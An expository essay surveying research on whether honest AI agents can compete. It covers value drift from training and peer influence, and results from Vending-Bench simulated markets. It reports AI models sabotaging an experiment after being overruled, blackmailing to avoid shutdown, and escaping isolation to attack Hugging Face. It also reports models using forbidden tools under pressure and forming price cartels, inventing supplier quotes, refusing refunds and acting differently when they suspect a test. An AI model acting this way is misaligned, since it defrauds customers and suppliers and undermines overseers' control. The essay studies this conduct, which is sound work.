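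Experiments show that better information helps people choose among AI systems, up to a point. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people delegate tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to any of ten AI systems of varying quality. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of bad systems. Given full information, they avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. Accuracy on hotel reviews is also much easier to measure than honesty under pressure.

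Independent certification could save each buyer from having to check AI systems themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies can't currently charge more for responsible AI because buyers can't recognise it, and that reliable outside certificates would change this. Buyers do seem to want such information. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with real incentives, participants would pay slightly more than the theoretically optimal amount for a label showing whether an AI system handled personal data safely. That label was always accurate. If a certifier often made mistakes, the problem with penalties would return, because companies could profit more from passing the test than from meeting the standard behind it.

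Business customers have more influence than individuals, and they use it mainly to protect themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* covers a report that large companies are limiting their use of advanced models to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system, designed with help from more than 100 customers, that checks for misuse while keeping the data in storage the customer controls. Anthropic had found some misuse, such as the theft of customers' credentials, hard to detect without monitoring traffic, but customers' wish for privacy changed how it monitors its models.

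Nearly all of this evidence concerns how an AI system treats its users. The delivery company in the opening example had no complaint about its sales agent, which lied only to shopkeepers. The shopkeepers could refuse to buy from the company, but they had no say in which agent it used, and the company had good commercial reasons to keep the one that lied.

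## How training and peers change an agent's values

The honest delivery company can respond to its losses by retraining its sales agent on whatever wins shops as customers. If the agent learns to lie, the company has replaced displacement with value drift. Drift can also happen without retraining, because instructions, deadlines and the example of other agents can change how a model behaves from one day to the next.

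### Would an agent defend its goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents will resist changes to their goals. An agent judges every plan by its current goals, including a plan to change those goals. A sales agent that wants shopkeepers to hear true delivery times can predict that it would mislead them if it came to want only sales. That outcome is bad by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants paperclips or power, so aggressive agents should be as hard to change as cooperative ones.

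Omohundro allowed for exceptions, one of which applies to competition. An agent may gain by letting an opponent see it change its goals. For example, it might come to value revenge so that its threats are believable. Competition can therefore give an agent a reason to change goals it would otherwise protect.

The argument assumes that the agent has definite goals, foresees the change and can do something about it. Current language models only partly meet these conditions. Training software adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of examples, and the model can usually affect the result only through the answers it gives. Each adjustment is small, and the model's goals have already shifted slightly by the time of the next one. An agent that would resist one large change might therefore accept the same change spread over ten thousand steps.

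A model's aims also depend on its circumstances. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* describes a test in which models could finish a task with either permitted or forbidden tools. They used the forbidden tools 18.6 percent of the time under relaxed conditions, and more than twice as often when time or steps ran short. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that agents running simulated vending businesses also broke rules for profit without being told to.

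Some models interfere with training they object to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The agent had objected that the next experiment would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew consent, and its managers had overruled it. In 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment 11 times and openly blocked or changed it 8 times. Kimi K2.6 acted in secret once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined, although most sometimes stopped or altered the experiment and told the team.

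Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would produce such behaviour, so the rates cannot be used to rank the models. The agents were also defending an ability of a model in training, which is not quite the same as defending their own goals. Still, the results suggest that the resistance Omohundro predicted is possible but far from automatic, since the agents did not interfere in more than half of the runs.

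Anthropic has a different explanation for an earlier case, in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company thinks the behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. On this account, the model was imitating a character rather than reasoning that survival would serve its goals. Different training could then produce a better or worse character.

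### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens when training rewards a model for winning over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one.

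El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce whichever of two versions most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

Neither method explicitly rewards lying, but lies will spread if they tend to appear in winning messages. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an ordinary one 60 percent of the time. If training keeps only the winners, the share of pitches with an invented detail rises to 2.4 percent after one round and 4.9 percent after five. The same arithmetic describes how liars spread through a population, except that here the competition is among a single agent's drafts.

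The paper's summary reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 7.5 means that the audience preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's 57.5 percent of the time. The increases in falsehood are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. The two sales figures come from different training methods and the two election figures from different models, so only the social media figures describe a single model trained in one way.

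The table puts matching results together, all for text feedback and all in percent.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with the falsehood before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
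| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The sales result is weak. Llama's increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which could be noise in the judging, since GPT-4o, which judged the messages, put the untrained model's rate between 1.8 and 2.5 percent in three attempts. Qwen's increase of 31 false posts per thousand is much too large to be explained by such noise. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate while also winning more often. Harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five kinds of harm that El and Zou looked for.

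El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of life stories. Training again made the models more persuasive. Populist rhetoric rose by 19 percent on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6 percent. The audience used in training evidently affects which kinds of misbehaviour increase.

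El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model's product descriptions on real people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. But these people only read pairs of descriptions. They never received a product that differed from its description, returned one or met the same seller again, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes honesty an advantage in repeated dealings. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented facts, which could weaken the effect. If people let AI assistants shop for them, however, sales agents will be selling to language models, as they did in the simulation.

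Developers can block some of this training. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

### How much rule-following does selection favour?

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how often an agent shaped by selection will follow a rule of conduct that interferes with its task. As in Lo and Zhao's model of emergency repairs, the danger is an event that hits every copy of an agent at once. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between completing the task and following the rule, and the environment then rewards one choice. Copies that made the rewarded choice multiply, and the others leave no successors.

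Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations. A single copy has the best chance if it always chooses the task, but if every copy does so, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share f of the copies choose the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

growth rate = p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f) + a constant

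This is highest when f equals p. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which 80 percent of the copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68 percent of the time. After ten generations, a lineage in which 95 percent choose the task is typically about a quarter as large.

If the market rewards lying in 30 percent of generations, selection favours a lineage in which 30 percent of the copies lie. It favours a completely honest lineage only if the market never rewards lying.

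The result assumes that a copy leaves no successors after the wrong choice, but an honest agent that loses a sale usually stays in business. Brennan and colleagues note that if copies can survive refusing a rewarded task, always following the rule may be best even when breaking it sometimes pays. Suppose that honest copies keep a fraction r of their normal growth when lying pays, while liars still lose everything when honesty pays. Under the growth formula, never lying is then best as long as lying pays in no more than a fraction r of generations. For example, if honest copies keep 30 percent of their growth when lying pays, never lying is best even if lying pays in 30 percent of generations, though this depends on the severe penalty for liars.

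How well an agent does also depends on how it chooses between completing its task and following a rule. An agent that considers only the task does best in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only the task. Outside the sandbox, it lasts until the first time conduct matters, which takes five generations on average in the 80 percent example.

Another agent might give the task and the rule fixed weights, a and b, so that

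chance of breaking the rule = 1 / (1 + e^(b × importance of the rule − a × value of the task))

In a numerical example, Brennan and colleagues chose the weights that best fitted what people reward, about 2.2 for the task and 3.0 for the rule. An agent with these weights breaks a rule of importance 2.5, which people never want broken, 0.5 percent of the time when the task is worth 1, 29 percent when it is worth 3, and 97 percent when it is worth 5. Such an agent becomes likely to break any rule if the task is worth enough, and competition tends to raise the value of winning.

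A third agent learns from experience in each type of situation separately. If it has met a situation n times and breaking the rule was rewarded k times, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). A more valuable task doesn't make this agent more likely to break the rule, because the formula ignores the task's value. With enough experience, the agent does whatever its environment rewards, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization when people provide the rewards. In their example, the learner eventually lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the agent with fixed weights.

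Later experience can undo what an agent has learned. Suppose people have rewarded the learner for following a rule 1,000 times, and its company then trains it in a sandbox that always rewards breaking it. The learner needs another 1,000 encounters before it breaks the rule half the time. But a single copy will probably break it at least once within 37 encounters, and at least one of 100 copies probably will within 4 encounters each. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience is easier to corrupt. If each encounter moves it a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, it will break the rule more than half the time after at most seven encounters, no matter how long it had followed the rule before.

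Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned to predict which choice people would reward. Networks that kept training on their whole history broke rules about 12 percent of the time after 21 encounters with each situation in the sandbox. Those that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four encounters. A company could therefore slow the drift by including old lessons about conduct in every commercial retraining. What the new training rewards also matters, because a learner whose environment keeps rewarding violations nine times out of ten will eventually commit them that often.

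An agent cannot unlearn a built-in prohibition in this way. Rules against threats and deception are natural prohibitions for a cooperative, non-coercive agent. But if every wrong choice is fatal and breaking the rule is the right choice 5 percent of the time, a lineage that never breaks it survives only 20 encounters on average. The prohibition prevents drift but increases the risk of displacement. Brennan and colleagues favour prohibitions where the right conduct is well established and violations have serious consequences, and learning where people's judgments are uncertain or may change. They have proposed an experiment to test the theory on a language model. Their theoretical model assumes that agents cannot deceive whoever hands out the rewards, so its results are optimistic for capable agents.

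### The example of other agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been looking for ways to cheat after they were mistakenly given impossible tasks.

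The agents often recognised that they were going beyond what OpenAI had authorised. One noted this and continued anyway, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Others wanted to help the group even when they gained nothing, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, but first asked the group for consent and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed the email as manipulative. Such doubts rarely limited what agents did, however, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

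These agents shared what they knew, honoured one another's requests and made sacrifices for the group, all to attack an outsider. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that groups which cooperate well can harm everyone else. An agent loyal to its peers may therefore be easier to draw into misconduct than a selfish one, at least if the peers are already misbehaving.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it, but this figure does not measure the influence of peers, because the agents shared a goal and many were trying to cheat before they found one another. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a controlled test by the security company Check Point that comes closer to measuring that influence. An agent had to write a financial report that required a file from a forbidden folder, so the honest course was to say it was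 stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates, which the researchers had written in advance.

The agent was less likely to break the rule when teammates argued for breaking it. It opened the folder 33 percent of the time without such arguments, 11 percent when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9 percent when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and 17 percent when a teammate asked it to return a favour. Hearing that teammates had broken the rule made it more likely to do so. In the main series of tests, it opened the folder 44 percent of the time when no teammate gave in, and 98 percent when eight teammates first promised to obey the rule and then reported that they had opened the folder.

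The agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason for any of its more than 400 violations. A supervisor who relied on its explanations would have missed the teammates' influence, although at least one agent in the Hugging Face attack did mention its peers. Laurmaa's team tested one model and adjusted the task so that the agent would start out undecided. A model with firmer rules might have been swayed less. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which conformity also led models to wrong answers and unsafe values.

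This suggests that an honest agent in a dishonest market may be in more danger from watching rivals lie than from hearing their arguments for lying. The danger could pass quickly, since a fresh copy of the agent hasn't seen the rivals lie. It becomes permanent if the company later trains the agent on its most profitable runs and some of these include misconduct it copied from others.

### Do trained values hold in new situations?

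A company can train and test its agent on only a few of the situations it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looks for training that carries over to the rest. Older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training worked better when it used conversations in which the model gives good advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. This cut the model's own misconduct on the test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

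Models seem to behave better when their training explains the reasons for good conduct. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good answers reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, while training on the same answers with ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3 percent. About 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. Anthropic's shorter post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

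Models still misbehave in other situations. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated experiment, five recent Claude models never resorted to secret sabotage in 100 runs, but they openly overrode their managers in 10 to 65 percent of runs, depending on the model. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a failing company who had paid himself $35,000. The model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left the payment out of a reply to a worried investor and removed it from the accounts. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In a similar run, the same model saw the problem at the start and refused to send the notice. A single success or refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when the details change.

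Of the changes competition could bring, higher stakes are the most likely. Brennan and colleagues trained some of their small networks to repeat whichever of their own actions had earned rewards. These networks never broke a firm rule at the stakes used in training, but they broke it 69 to 83 percent of the time when the task was worth twice the highest value used in training. The networks that learned to predict what people would reward broke it only 8 or 9 percent of the time. A developer could test a larger model for this weakness by keeping the rule the same and steadily raising the value of breaking it.

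A model that learns to misbehave on one task in training can also misbehave on others. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated tasks.

The most important question for a company under competitive pressure is whether an AI system's good values survive long training for something else. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten kinds of misconduct in small models. It cautioned that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misconduct, and it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. El and Zou trained models for commercial success and then checked their honesty, but the models were small and went through about a thousand examples only once. A company might retrain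 a sales agent this way every week for years.

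## What happened when AI models competed in simulated markets

A company's sales agent may have to buy stock, set prices, bargain and answer complaints in the same week, and a dishonest rival can gain an advantage in any of these tasks. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, tests language models on a similar job. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, and is scored only on its bank balance at the end. It finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, sets prices and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. It pays $2 a day for the site, and its business closes if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, reliable ones can go bankrupt, and customers write to demand refunds.

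Vending-Bench Arena places several vending machines at one location, each run by a different model. The models can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the models in the July 2026 contest knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human names, so none of them could tell which model it was facing. They could also report a rival to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that every message to the management received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. An honest model in the Arena therefore has no outside authority to protect it from dishonest rivals.

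The Arena mainly measures displacement, and it uses money as a proxy for survival. Nobody retrains a model during its year of trading, and earning more money does not lead to more copies of a model. Any drift in values would happen while the developer trains the model's successor.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6 played against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and its own predecessor, Opus 4.5, and organised a price cartel. Inc. quotes its proposal that everyone charge $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3 for water. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock. If these were the competitors it had misled, it profited by making their alternatives worse, like the employer in Zimmerman's island example. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers.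 According to Claude World, it got a 40 percent discount from one by claiming to be a loyal, exclusive customer, although it had been ordering from others.

Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way, but it earned less in the Arena than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used cleaner methods. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and Opus 4.7 refunded none. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels.

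Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but lost to both it and GPT-5.5. The report found none of the lying or power-seeking of the earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, less often than they had. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in a single run for a "membership" that sounded worthless.

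One of Opus 4.8's cartels raised the price of the main drinks by about 34 percent. When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that a price war would ruin the competitor first and asked it to return to the agreed prices. Cutting prices is ordinary competition, but this threat was improper pressure because Opus 4.8 used it to enforce an agreement at customers' expense.

Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the earlier habits. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 started every cartel, and Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations while GPT-5.5 always declined. Fable 5 also told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

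Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Part of the gap may exist because Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

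In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also set a record of $11,182 in the single-player test, where no rival could undercut it, though TechRepublic presents that figure as a result of competition. The same month, Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

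Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also invented quotes from suppliers' competitors. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little. Over six Arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and that there was no clear penalty. It was right about the penalty, but it saved less than the $400 it lost by.

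### Breaking a cartel

GPT-5.6 Sol treated customers better than it treated its rivals. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it dropped its own price to $2.14.

In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent difference can decide nearly every sale. If the three sellers had split the customers evenly at $2.15, each would have earned about 22 cents per customer at the site. A seller that cheated by charging $2.14 and took all the customers would earn 64 cents per customer, but only until the others responded. If they started a price war that left nobody any profit, two days of it would cost the cheater slightly more than it had gained from one day of cheating. Cheating is therefore most tempting when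 rivals are slow to notice or the year is almost over, as in any repeated game with a known last round.

The number of broken truces is a poor measure of how cooperative a model is. Breaking a price truce deceives the model's partners, but keeping it overcharges customers, so a cooperative, non-coercive agent would decline the agreement, as GPT-5.5 did in June. Kimi K3 broke the fewest truces in July and finished with less than half as much money as either rival, but keeping a cartel's prices while others undercut them is wrong and also a poor strategy.

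### Later models

In September, three newer models no longer colluded but still lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still refused refunds and deceived suppliers. In one single-player run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. That supplier then matched the $1.00 price.

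That lie cut the price of a soda by 26 percent. A machine that sold ten sodas a day would save almost $1,300 a year, more than ten times what GPT-5.6 Sol spent on refunds in an average game. If dishonesty raises profits anywhere in this test, it is probably in bargaining with suppliers. The simulated suppliers don't check buyers' claims or warn one another about liars, whereas real wholesalers would at least ask to see an invoice.

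GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule excludes memory errors, but it will miss some lies by models that show little of their reasoning.

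### Did the liars earn more?

Many more models have played alone than have competed in the Arena, so the single-player scores allow a rough comparison. The table gives average final balances over five or six runs.

| Model | Average balance | Caught lying to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
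| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that Andon Labs caught lying averaged about $10,700, and the other three averaged about $10,900. Opus 4.8 was not caught lying either, but it finished below the tenth-place total of $7,343. Including it would lower the second group's average to about $10,000 or less. Either way, the difference between the groups is small compared with the differences within each group.

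All three models marked "No" come from OpenAI, so the table may partly reflect differences between companies. Comparisons within each company give opposite results. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than GPT-6 Sol, though a year of its trading cost $810 in model usage fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 gave up lying and earned much less than Opus 4.7.

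Competition also reversed both rankings. Playing alone, Opus 4.7 earned far more than GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 earned somewhat more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the Arena the GPT model came out ahead both times. Perhaps false quotes help a seller most when it has no competitors, while a seller with competitors at the same site depends more on setting the right price each day. If so, the single-player test exaggerates the advantage of lying in a market. But the Arena results come from only a handful of games.

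### Honesty and gullibility

Opus 4.8's loss is the best evidence in this series that good conduct loses money, but Andon Labs describes several weaknesses unrelated to its scruples. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. It priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price after sales stopped, which it justified as "premium positioning". It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes.

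Restraint may explain some of Opus 4.8's weakness in bargaining. Opus 4.7 paid suppliers about half as much as Opus 4.8, and the quotes it invented probably helped. Yet GPT-5.5 bargained with real prices and beat both in the Arena. An honest buyer can ask several wholesalers for offers and show each one the lowest. This takes more work than making up a number but gives the seller the same reason to lower the price.

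When Andon Labs lowered Opus 4.8's reasoning effort one step from the maximum, the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. This is a more direct test of whether scruples caused the losses. If they had, lower effort should not have helped so much, unless it also weakened the scruples. Andon Labs suspects that a memory problem caused the losses. When a model runs out of space for text, it must condense what it has written so far, and it loses details each time. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the lower setting and had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

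The payments to fraudsters came from gullibility. An agent can check a wholesaler's record, start with a small order and refuse to pay for a membership it doesn't need, all without deceiving anyone. Still, training Opus 4.8 to be considerate might also have made it too ready to go along with others, which would fit its habit of accepting invitations to cartels. Anthropic found it better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat easier to manipulate in several agent tasks, for example through prompt injection (planting instructions in the material a model reads). A post reproduced on Backlist links this weakness to the Vending-Bench result, but one model is not enough to tell whether training connects considerateness and gullibility.

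Too much suspicion can also be expensive. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the single-player test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the test does contain dishonest suppliers, but it needed to find the trustworthy ones and buy from them in bulk.

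### Diplomacy, where players expect lies

The board game Diplomacy separates honesty from gullibility in another way, because every player knows that promises may be false. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private. They then write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, and no rule requires them to keep their promises.

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta had designed it to send messages that matched its planned moves, but Peter Park and colleagues later read the game records and found planned betrayals. In one, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England. Its success is therefore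 weaker evidence than it first seemed that a mostly honest player can win. A program that describes its current plan truthfully can still mislead if it changes the plan whenever that helps it, or if the plan itself is to deceive someone.

Contests between language models have favored liars more clearly. When the media company Every set models against one another in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won most often and deceived its allies freely. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon a partner by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. o3 then betrayed Claude and won. Claude could have checked the rules and refused the offer without lying.

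The board game Diplomacy is a harsh setting for cooperative agents. It has a fixed number of territories, so players can't all gain from trade, and a betrayed player may not survive long enough to retaliate. In a simulated vending machine business, by contrast, an operator cheated by one supplier can find another.

### Instructions, simulation and the number of games

Andon Labs told the models that their bank balance was the sole measure of success, and in the runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 the instructions said to do whatever it took to maximise it. Some readers of the results think this makes the misconduct hard to interpret, since a model might reasonably take the test for a game in which bluffing is allowed, like Diplomacy. Others reply that the suppliers, unlike Diplomacy players, had not agreed to be deceived, and that many people would refuse to lie even in a pretend business that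 paid them only for profit. GPT-5.5 did not invent quotes or withhold refunds under the same instructions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

Models can behave better or worse when they know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the test might punish collusion. Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 held back because it feared the consequences, and contrasted it with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 might behave worse in a market where it expected no punishment.

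Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it does. If so, competition would first weaken the kinds of honesty that are hardest to check.

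All of these results come from a small number of games. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the paper on the original single-player test, found that results varied widely and that every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. Newer models are more consistent, but one bad run can still shift a five-run average. GPT-6 Sol's lead of more than $2,400 in average balance is better evidence of its advantage than its three wins in four games, because if three models were evenly matched, one of them would win at least three of four games a third of the time.

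Differences in ability are the hardest to remove. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ in their makers, training and skill at arithmetic as well as in their honesty, and any of these could determine which model wins a price war. A fairer comparison would run the same model twice against the same rivals, once with the usual instructions and once with an added rule to deal honestly. The gap between the two balances would measure how much money that model lost by being honest. Such a rule would probably change the model's behavior somewhat. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of models that manage other AI agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested.

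An AI system that cheats real customers can't excuse it on the grounds that nobody gets hurt, as it could in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI systems invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses it lists, including a service for funeral programs and another called Santa Picked Up, had made eleven sales in total, and all eight were losing money. At that stage, the models' main difficulty was finding customers, whether or not they were willing to cheat them.

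## Limiting the contest: agreements, rules and their dangers

In the vending contests, a model could report a cheating rival to the management, but it received only an automatic reply. A manager who fined liars and broke up price cartels would have changed which strategies were profitable, without making any honest model a better trader. Cooperative agents that cannot win on equal terms may still do well if they, or the people behind them, can change the rules.

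Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete also concludes that if some kind of agent has a built-in advantage over good ones, people must either stop anyone from creating it or stop it from growing large enough to matter. Carlsmith's examples include limits on settling space, reproduction, economic growth, technical progress and military power. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

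### Agreements and bans

Some limits don't have to be forced on unwilling parties. In the earlier race for 100 galaxies, the good civilisation and the paperclip maximizer both want a treaty against burning galaxies, so they only have to make it trustworthy. A side that cheated alone would have 54 usable galaxies instead of 50. If inspectors caught every violation, a deposit worth slightly more than 4 galaxies would remove the incentive to cheat. If they caught half, it would have to be worth slightly more than 8.

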